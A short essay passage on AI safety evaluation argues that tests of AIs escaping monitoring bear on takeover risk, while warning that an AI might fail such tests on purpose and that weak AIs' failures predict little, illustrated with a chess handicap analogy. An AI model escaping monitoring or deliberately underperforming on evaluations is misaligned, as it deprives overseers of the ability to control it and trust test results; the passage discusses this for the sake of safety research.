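Tests of whether AIs can escape monitoring are also useful, because many takeover routes depend on escaping it. Repeated failures by AIs that were really trying to escape would be some evidence that people could stop a takeover early. But an AI might fail on purpose, and a weak AI's failure is a poor guide to whether a stronger one would fail. In chess, for example, the grandmasters' results in January 2022 suggested that a program couldn't give away a knight and still beat them, but by 2025 Nakamura was losing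 to a program even with an extra rook.
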